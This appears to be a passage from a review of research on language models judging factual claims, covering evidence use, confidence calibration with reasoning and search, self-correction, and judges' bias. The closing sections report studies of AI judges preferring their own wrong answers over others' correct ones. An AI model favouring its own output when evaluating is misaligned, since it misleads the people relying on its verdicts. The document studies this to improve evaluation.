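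Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they were shown this claim alone and asked to review it, but they mostly ignored the flaw in the group chat. Adding valid statistics to the description of a method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had little influence, so the models responded to whether a method sounded appropriate, but they didn't check whether the numbers were possible. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest made almost no difference.

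The models' reasoning texts help explain why turning on reasoning didn't fix this. In the customer example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of trials but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one case, the other sources pointed to about 82% and the analyst to 49%. Sonnet called the analyst's interval suspicious, but still gave the analysis significant weight and settled on 52–55%.

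The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models. The classifiers could usually tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the models read a claim alone, but did no better than chance when the models read four sources together. The paper suggests that, because published statistics are almost always consistent with one another, training teaches models to treat methodological language as a sign of quality but gives them little practice at finding impossible numbers.

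Telling the models to think critically didn't help. A checklist naming the exact flaws reduced some models' trust in the impossible statistics, but it also reduced their trust in valid ones, so the paper dismisses the effect as general scepticism. That seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, since the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. However, the checklist made Qwen3-32B trust both kinds more, and writing one requires knowing the flaw in advance. The task was to estimate a number, so the influence scores don't translate directly into a rate of wrong true/false verdicts.

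The search query partly determines which pages a judging model receives. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had the open model Llama 3.1 write a supporting, a refuting or a neutral text about each claim, then used that text to retrieve evidence. About half of the evidence was unique to each slant, but the final verdicts were stable. This counts somewhat against the prediction that slanted searches lead to wrong verdicts. But the verdicts would also be stable if the model relied mainly on what it learned in training rather than on the evidence.

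### When the judge misreads the right page

Giving a model the ideal document can still make its verdict worse. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims that misrepresent the real studies they cite. The models judged each claim from their own knowledge or with the full text of the cited study. When they had the study, a detailed prompt told them to summarise it, find the parts that support or contradict the claim, and then give a verdict.

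| Model | Rejected, own knowledge | Rejected, full study | Accepted, own knowledge | Accepted, full study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 7.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.0% | 76.2% | 8.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 73.4% | 4.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 44.6% | 12.7% | 38.6% |

Every model accepted more false claims after it was given the studies they misrepresented. A likely reason is that a misrepresented study contains something close to the claim. If a trial found an effect in mice, a claim about people will share most of its vocabulary with the paper, and the model has to detect that the trial didn't show the effect in people.

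The comparison has weaknesses, though. All 84 claims are false, so a model that rejected most health claims would score well even if it couldn't tell true ones from false ones. The claims and the expert reviews of them are public, so the models may have been trained on the answers. The prompts also differed, and their wording had a large effect. With the full study and a short prompt, GPT-5 rejected only 32.5% of the claims. The detailed prompt raised this by 42 points, mostly by changing "not enough information" verdicts to "incorrect". It reduced the share of claims that GPT-5 accepted by only 5 points.

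### Larger models and extra checks on the same evidence

A developer whose judge misreads evidence might switch to a larger model or add more checks. Pavlíček and colleagues compared these options after restoring the relevant evidence. For each of the 300 claims, they gave the models the annotators' short answers to questions about that claim, mixed with passages from other claims. All models ran without search and with reasoning turned off.

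They also built a procedure called a Tribunal. Two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations exist. A third role, the auditor, reads each quotation without knowing which side proposed it. The program then derives a verdict from the remaining findings, or abstains.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Claims decided | Correct when decided |
|---|---|---|---|
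| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| One judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Five votes by the smaller judge | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal with the smaller model in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The larger judge got 30 fewer claims right, 28 of them true claims, because it required more proof. It was about as good at catching false claims. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the larger one answered that there was not enough information.

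Size alone was therefore no safeguard, but the larger model wasn't worse at reading the evidence. Someone who wants few wrong verdicts might prefer its 81% to the smaller model's 75%. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the prompt on the smaller model, so a prompt written for the larger one might close the gap. The largest judge they tested had 31 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how the leading commercial models would compare.

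Taking the majority of five votes from the smaller judge, each with the passages in a different order, raised its score by ten claims. Letting the Tribunal overrule that judge whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict raised the score by nine, at a similar cost. Both gains are small, given that only one of the single judge and the five-vote majority was correct on 8% of the claims. The Tribunal alone did worse than a single judge because it abstained on 132 claims.

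The result of a Tribunal depended mostly on the model in the auditor's role. Two Tribunals with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. Checking that a quotation exists doesn't establish that it is relevant. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, a Tribunal without the relevant evidence found a passage about a prank website called React 365. The models in both proposing roles quoted it as a refutation, the 9-billion-parameter auditor agreed, and the program issued a verdict of "refuted". A larger auditor rejected the same quotation.

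### When the evidence contradicts what the model believes

A model may understand the evidence and still not follow it. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked each model for repeated verdicts without evidence. They counted a belief as confident if every verdict was the same. When the belief was wrong, they gave the model accurate evidence. When it was right, they gave the model evidence in which GPT-4o had changed key names or reversed the meaning. The table covers only confident beliefs.

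| Model | Corrected a wrong belief | Kept a right belief |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 40% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 31% | 30% |

Accurate evidence corrected fewer than half of each model's confident errors, while altered evidence overturned 60% of GPT-4o-mini's confident correct judgments and 70% of Llama's. A general resistance to changing judgments can't explain both results, since these two models changed theirs more often in response to false evidence than to true evidence.

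The evidence GPT-4o wrote may have been clearer than the genuine evidence, because text written to contradict a claim probably does so directly, while genuine evidence can be indirect. Claims that a model gets wrong every time may also be harder than the rest. Following altered evidence is a mistake only if the judge's task is to decide whether a claim is true, rather than whether the document supports it.

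Accurate evidence corrected DeepSeek-v3's errors more often when the model was less confident. It corrected 67% of wrong verdicts when the model's answers had varied between attempts, compared with 41% when they had all agreed. Asking a model several times before searching can therefore identify claims on which evidence is likely to change the verdict.

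## Measurements of whether confidence tracks correctness

Chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval change a model's confidence as well as its verdicts, and confidence doesn't always change in line with accuracy. Either method can correct many errors but make the remaining ones harder to find, because the model gives those wrong answers with near certainty.

### P(True) and the effect of source text in 2022

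Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic measured P(True) in models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave each model the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether each was true. The largest model's P(True) closely matched the share of answers that were correct, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes.

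The models' own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming problems and passages with a missing last word were harder for the models to judge. With only a general prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers. Adding twenty solved examples from the same task greatly improved calibration but did less to help the models rank right answers above wrong ones.

Showing the model several of its own answers before it judged one of them improved its judgments further on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with programs and worked solutions to math problems. For example, the model might be given five attempts to name the third president of the United States (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington) before judging whether "James Monroe" is correct. This probably helps because the model is given competing answers, not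 just the proposed one.

The researchers also trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before seeing any answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. On the missing-word task, which the training had not included, the AUROC was only 0.606.

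P(IK) also changed when the prompt included source material, although training had used only questions without it. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the prompt. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones. On mathematics problems, wrong hints raised P(IK), but less than correct ones did. Hints for a different problem lowered it.

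These changes go in the right direction, but the experiment didn't compare P(IK) with the model's accuracy once it had the article, so it can't show whether 78% was too high. P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general more than what this particular model knows. The researchers trained two models of equal size on different data and compared them on questions that only one answered correctly. One model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other got right.

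Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model with chatbot training and found that its probabilities were badly calibrated. Flattening them all by the same factor mostly fixed this. Today's commercial judges have had much more of this training, so they may not be as well calibrated as the 2022 models.

### Why reasoning can improve one confidence signal and weaken another

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and committed to their main analyses in advance. Across all the tests, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters stated 90% confidence on a set of logic puzzles but solved only 38% of them, while OpenAI's o3 stated 83% confidence on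 a set of science questions and answered 98% correctly.

The researchers report that stated confidence correlated with the true chance of being right at 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. These figures seem to come from LifeEval, a test in which the model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probabilities. LifeEval varies difficulty well, but it does not test judgments of factual claims.

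The models may also have memorised the tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But memorisation doesn't explain the whole advantage. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 rarely showed such signs, and on answers with no sign of memorisation, both had a lower ECE than any of the non-reasoning models.

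On factual questions the advantage was much smaller. The table averages the published results for each group of models. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Test | Gap, reasoning models | Gap, other models | ECE, reasoning models | ECE, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | −1 point | +14 points | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | +8 points | +12 points | 0.10 | 0.12 |
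| Science questions (SciQ) | −6 points | −4 points | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Supplied answers (HaluEval) | +14 points | +19 points | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The HaluEval test comes closest to judging claims. Each model received a short passage, a question and an answer, and gave the probability that the answer was correct. Only 52% of the answers were correct. On average, o3 gave a probability of 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4, also in the reasoning group, gave 96%. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own and told it not to change its mind, which may have encouraged high confidence. Even so, the choice of model mattered more here than whether it belonged to the reasoning group.

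The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The groups contain separately trained models, and Michael and colleagues prompted both groups to reason on every test except HaluEval. They put Gemini 2.5 Flash in the non-reasoning group, although it has a reasoning mode.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the same open models with and without a request to reason in the prompt. It uses AUROC to measure how well each model's token probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77. A small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 67.4% to 87.9%, while its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Without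 reasoning, the models tended to give wrong answers lower probabilities than right ones, but after reasoning they gave both similarly high probabilities.

The researchers then tested eight methods of detecting false answers, using several models, prompts and sets of questions. Some methods use token probabilities or internal activations, some ask the model about its answer, and some compare repeated answers. Reasoning lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it made no difference. A method based on token probabilities got worse in 64 of 96 combinations, and one that measures how much repeated answers differ got worse in 48 of 96. These counts don't show how large the changes were.

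Cheng and colleagues name stated certainty as one of the signals that worsened most, but their counts don't support this as a general pattern. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stated certainty got worse in only 6 of 18 comparisons, the fewest of the eight methods. Their totals imply that it got worse in 42 of 96 combinations elsewhere. In one example where it did get worse, a model that reasoned about Walter Matthau's first film appealed to "reliable sources" and gave a wrong answer, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

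The two studies are therefore compatible. Reasoning distorts token probabilities the most, because they mostly reflect the answer that the reasoning has already named. Michael and colleagues saw the same problem in their data and treated those probabilities as biased. In three models that gave both a written confidence number and an answer-token probability, the written number was usually slightly better calibrated. It can still reflect doubts that came up during the reasoning.

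A lower AUROC also doesn't mean that more errors get past the user. Llama made about 111 errors on ARC-Challenge without reasoning and about 27 with it. Someone using the answers without reasoning would have to find and correct 84 errors to get down to the 27 that the answers with reasoning contain before any checking. Reasoning may have removed mainly low-confidence errors and left high-confidence ones, which would lower AUROC even if the model's confidence in each remaining error hadn't changed.

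Longer reasoning can also make a model overstate how certain a claim is. When Lacombe and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the confidence levels that climate experts had assigned to statements, its ratings were on average 6% too high without reasoning and 21% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. For the strength of the evidence that various substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 16% without reasoning to 36% with a budget of 320 tokens. These ratings concern the experts' certainty, so a model could get them wrong and still estimate accurately how likely its own answers are to be right. But the shift resembles the fall in "uncertain" verdicts when Qiu and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models.

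### Search raises accuracy and confidence together

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four commercial models on 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, with and without the providers' web search. The models stated their confidence in each answer. When search was available, they decided whether to use it, up to twice per question. The current version of the paper reports experiments from August 2026.

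| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Search made every model more accurate but worsened every model's ECE, and Kale concludes that the models became systematically overconfident. If so, the reported numbers can't all be right. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate because confidence can't exceed 100%. With search, GPT-5 was wrong on 9.3% of the questions, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.093, which is below its ECE of 0.10 without search. The reported 0.17 would also require a great deal of underconfidence.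 The other three models' ECEs with search are above their error rates too.

The Brier scores raise the same doubt. GPT-5's rose from 0.15 to 0.29, which is worse than it would get by answering "50%" every time. If GPT-5 had claimed complete certainty on every question, its score would have been only 0.093. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. According to another table, GPT-5 searched on 655 questions and got 237 of those right when search was off. Even if it got all the others right, its accuracy without search would be 47%, not 75.5%. Kale's study is therefore weak evidence on calibration.

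Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that search makes a model more confident in its errors. They compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One answered from memory, one received a prompt that let it use a tool, and one had further training in using the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers averaged each version's stated confidence over the questions that all three got wrong.

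| Questions and tool | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model was more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, and less confident when it used code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code can fail with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may then treat the search itself as confirmation of its answer. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the subject of the questions as well as the tool, so code might not lower confidence on factual questions. Even with code, the model was almost 90% confident in its wrong answers.

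Training a model to search can make it more confident in its errors and still improve its overall calibration, because it makes fewer errors. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the model was right 15.5% of the time from memory and 43.1% after training with search. If its confidence from memory was about 88% on all questions, it was overconfident by about 72 points. After training, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.53, or 53 points, so its overall calibration probably improved.

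Better search can reduce overconfidence further by raising accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, a filtered subset of SimpleQA, the trained model was already very confident when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but it answered only 34.8% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.61. With live web search, it answered 76.2% correctly, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 24 points.

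The researchers also tried to correct the confidence through training. An existing method rewards the model for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence $q$. A wrong answer with zero confidence then earns the same reward as a right answer with zero confidence, so the model loses little by giving up. The method cut the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues kept the two cases apart:

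$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of confidence in the reward. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, and confidence still raises the reward only when the answer is right. With this reward, accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%, ECE fell to 0.30, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. On SimpleQA Verified, which was not in the training data, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19. So training can remove much of the overconfidence without lowering accuracy, at least in small models (the largest in the study had 7 billion parameters).

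### Whether the task explains the disagreement about search

Lacombe and colleagues found that search brought the models' ratings closer to the experts'. On a scale from 0 (low confidence) to 3 (very high), Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating was 0.27 above the experts' at its best reasoning budget and 0.10 above with search. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the excess fell from 0.07 to 0.03. But the searches may have found the experts' published ratings, so the gain is weak evidence on whether the models are less confident when they are wrong.

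Forecasting is the opposite case, because a search can't find an outcome that hasn't happened yet. For Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, ten models estimated the probability of events such as election results and economic figures. The 150 questions came from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on such events. Each model made forecasts at five points between the opening and closing of betting, with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The search returned only pages from before the date of the forecast, and the models didn't see the market price. The researchers compared the Brier score of each model with that of the market price at the time:

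$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

A skill of zero means the model did as well as the market, and a negative skill means it did worse. Search improved the overall skill of all ten models by 0.14 to 0.59, but none beat the market overall. Search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date.

The benefit of search depended heavily on the date. Just after betting opened, search changed skill by between −0.08 and +0.21. Just before betting closed, when news reports could come close to settling the question, it raised every model's skill by at least 0.73. Search helped all ten models on questions about economic figures and sports, but hurt seven on politics and six on science and technology. On political questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search, with a skill of −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with search.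 Each subject had only 30 questions and the paper gives no margins of error, so the differences between subjects could partly be due to chance.

The difference in tasks therefore explains some of the disagreement. Search helps most when the web contains the answer or something close to it, and can do harm when it returns only material that hints at an answer. A model has more reason to stay uncertain when forecasting, whereas on a factual question it may treat any page on the subject as proof.

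The measurements also differ. A Brier score improves when a model assigns better probabilities to individual events, even if its calibration stays the same. Lee and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the finding that search makes a model more confident in its errors. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of task and measure calibration and ranking separately. The existing evidence suggests that good search improves calibration overall, because it leaves fewer errors to be overconfident about, but makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

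### Choosing which claims a person should check

Suppose a language model judges 60% of claims correctly without search and its average confidence is 65%, so it is overconfident by 5 points. If search raises its accuracy to 75% and its average confidence to 92%, it is then overconfident by 17 points.

The number of errors the person catches depends on how the confidence is distributed. Suppose that without search, the judge gives 750 verdicts with 58% confidence and 250 with 86%, and that with search, it gives 100 with 65% and 900 with 95%. The table assumes a plausible number of errors in each group.

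| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 400 | 250 |
| Average confidence | 65% | 92% |
| Verdicts the person reviews | 750 | 100 |
| Errors the person catches | 355 | 50 |
| Errors that remain | 45 | 200 |

Search made the judge better but left more than four times as many errors after review, because its higher confidence put fewer verdicts below the 80% threshold and cut the number of reviews from 750 to 100. If the person had time for only 100 reviews either way, about 353 errors would remain without search and 200 with it. With 750 reviews, 45 would remain without search and about 56 with it. So search is clearly worth having when reviewers are scarce, provided they review a fixed number of the least confident verdicts rather than use the 80% threshold.

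The confidence scores could still be useful despite the 17-point gap. If every wrong verdict had a lower confidence than every right one, a person could still find all 250 errors. A developer can correct uniform overconfidence by moving the threshold, but no threshold can separate right from wrong verdicts that have the same confidence.

When the confidence scores are close together, other signals can help to rank the verdicts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, repeated answers worked better than token probabilities but required more computation. The number of searches may also help. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 84% of the time after one search and 52% after two, presumably because it searched again when the first results hadn't settled the question. Kale also recommends checking whether the sources agree and how good the citations are.

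Whichever signal a developer uses, they have to set the threshold using claims with known answers, judged with the same aids switched on. Reviewers should also check a random sample of high-confidence verdicts. In the example with search, checking 100 random verdicts with 95% confidence would turn up about 22 errors, while the stated confidence implies 5.

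## Experiments on judging one's own answers and on seeing the answerer's reasoning

When a chatbot checks its own draft, its input usually includes the draft and often the reasoning that led to it. That text may help by showing which facts the answer depends on, but it may also lead the model to repeat its mistake. Researchers have studied this by varying what the model is given when it checks an answer.

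### Thinking again without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether a model can improve an answer just by reviewing it. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again with its own criticism in the prompt. It could repeat this review once.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from such reviews. Huang and colleagues found that those gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop. The experimenters left an answer alone if it was already right, so a review could not lower accuracy. The table shows accuracy with and without this use of the correct answers for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

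| Model and test | First answer | Two reviews, right answers protected | Two reviews, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school word problems (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school word problems (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
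| GPT-4, questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The gains with protection are weak evidence about a model's judgment. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that learns its answer is wrong can try another. Two random guesses among the remaining options would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it scored with protection.

Without protection, GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions fell to 38.1% after one review, so it must have changed at least half of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to look for problems can push it towards a wrong option, because the wrong options all look somewhat relevant. GPT-4 kept its answers more often, and its smaller losses could be due to chance because it was tested on only 100 or 200 questions per set. For the later GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers tried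 three wordings of the review prompt, and none raised accuracy on either test.

Reviewing answers also takes extra computation, which a developer could use in other ways. In a variant called debate, several copies of ChatGPT read and criticised one another's answers. With nine responses, debate raised accuracy on the word problems from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

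These models are old, but more recent papers give little reason to think the problem has gone away. *AhaPro* (2026) still describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable. It also cites work in which models corrected their reasoning better when told where the error was, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to keep its original logic if its critique finds no errors. This might prevent needless changes, but the model still has to judge whether there is an error. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models, including reasoning models, and found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy during self-correction. Harder questions could explain both, so the extra length may not have caused the lower accuracy.

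### Asking about each fact separately

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its draft by writing and answering smaller questions. For example, if the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago", and removes her from the list because this contradicts the draft. The model uses only its own knowledge, with no search.

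The researchers compared several versions of the method using Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the check questions in a single prompt that also contained the draft. In the separate version, it answered each question in a new prompt without the draft. A third version added a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft.

| Version | Correct names in lists of people by birthplace | Correct items in lists from Wikipedia categories | Supported facts in biographies |
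|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint check | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Separate check | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Separate check with explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4% |

The joint check helped, but hiding the draft helped more on all three tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the difference to copying, since a model tends to repeat a false statement that is in its prompt. The list tests had only 55 or 56 questions each, so the exact differences there are uncertain.

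Checking also removed some correct answers. In the best version for birthplaces, the model answered all the check questions together without seeing its draft. This cut the average number of false names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. For biographies, the best version removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about one in twenty of the supported ones, as calculated from the published averages.

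A model may list Hillary Clinton among people born in New York, yet answer correctly that she was born in Chicago when asked separately. Llama answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its lists were right. The check questions are also easier, because they go from a person to a city. Writing the list requires going from a city to people, which the models in *Physics of Language Models* almost always failed to do. Some of the gain from checking therefore probably comes from reversing the question. A claim such as "Hillary Clinton was born in New York" already names the person, so judging it would not benefit from that reversal.

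The form of the question also mattered. On the Wikipedia categories, 22% of the items were correct after separate checks when the model wrote open questions, and 19% when it wrote yes/no questions. In a few examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. The difference is small, but it is relevant to any judge that labels a claim "true" or "false", because that is a yes/no question. A developer can avoid this tendency to agree by asking for the fact first and then comparing the answer with the claim.

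### Checking a draft with search

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a separate check, as in Chain-of-Verification, can still confirm a mistake if the model makes the same factual error each time. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) added outside information. Their model reasoned to an answer, searched Google, criticised the answer using the results and revised it, for up to three rounds. In a control condition, the model followed the same procedure but wrote the "evidence" itself.

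The table shows how often ChatGPT's answer exactly matched a reference answer, with 500 questions per set. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that allows for ambiguous wording.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, with reasoning | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Majority vote among ten answers | 52.6% | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| Review without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
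| Review with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Review with search, wrong answers only | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |

Search accounted for most of the improvement. Reviewing without search barely changed the results on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and it lowered the accuracy of an older model, text-davinci-003, on AmbigNQ from 44.2% to 42.0%. On TriviaQA, where ChatGPT already answered most questions correctly, voting did as well as search.

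The last row again shows the score when the correct answers are used to keep the model from changing anything it got right. On AmbigNQ, this score is 7.6 points higher than the score for ordinary review with search, so search led ChatGPT to abandon correct answers on up to 7.6% of the questions. Even a useful source can therefore introduce errors when the model can't tell which drafts need correcting.

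The order of the steps also mattered. ChatGPT scored 72.9% on TriviaQA when it answered from memory, 63.7% when it searched while working out its first answer, and 75.1% when it answered from memory and then used search to check that answer. The search tool returned at most 400 characters from one page, which may be too little to work out an answer from but enough to check one.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

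ChatGPT missed almost all of its own errors in FELM, but that test had no other model's answers for comparison. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with open models in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Each judge saw its own answer beside another model's, with no indication of who wrote which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. It saw every pair in both orders. The factual questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

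A judge can be right to prefer its own answer. When exactly one of the two answers was right and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) chose its own, that answer was correct 88.8% of the time. The researchers therefore measured harmful self-preference, which is how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. They tested judges that gave a direct verdict, the same judges with chain-of-thought prompting, and related models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

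| Judge | Direct verdict | Chain-of-thought prompting | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 48.1% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 63.6% | 40.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 68.4% | 63.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |

Reasoning reduced harmful self-preference for every judge, though three of the five reasoning models still chose their own wrong answer more than half the time. The reduction was larger on mathematics, where the average fell from 50% to 29% with chain-of-thought prompting and to 22% for the reasoning models. On MMLU, it fell from 66% to 54% and 49%, respectively. The theory predicts that reasoning will help more with calculation than with recall.

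These figures may overstate how much the verdicts improved. A judge that switches from "my answer is better" to "tie" lowers the score without finding the right answer, and the paper reports no overall accuracy for the judges that reasoned. The reasoning models also judged their own new answers, so the last column covers a different set of mistakes.

The results also depended heavily on which model gave the other answer. With direct verdicts, Llama 3.3 chose its own wrong answer over a right one from GPT-4o 25.0% of the time, but over a right one from Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) 94.3% of the time. A simple preference for its own answers wouldn't produce such a gap. GPT-4o probably explained its answers more convincingly, while the smaller model may often have been right by luck.

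*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge rates the substitute just as highly, its mistake has nothing to do with authorship. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% probability of being the better answer, and gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. It judged those questions poorly but showed no bias in its own favour.

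Some bias remained after the control. On open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) gave its own inferior answers 22.3%, 11.9 points more than it gave comparable answers from others. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same number for a different quantity, so it is best not to rely on that figure.

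With this control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that chain-of-thought prompting reduces the bias. That is compatible with the table above, because reasoning could make a judge better at hard questions in general without changing how it treats its own answers. A developer can reduce favouritism by disguising who wrote an answer, but this won't help a judge that doesn't know the subject, which needs a source or has to be replaced by a better-informed one.

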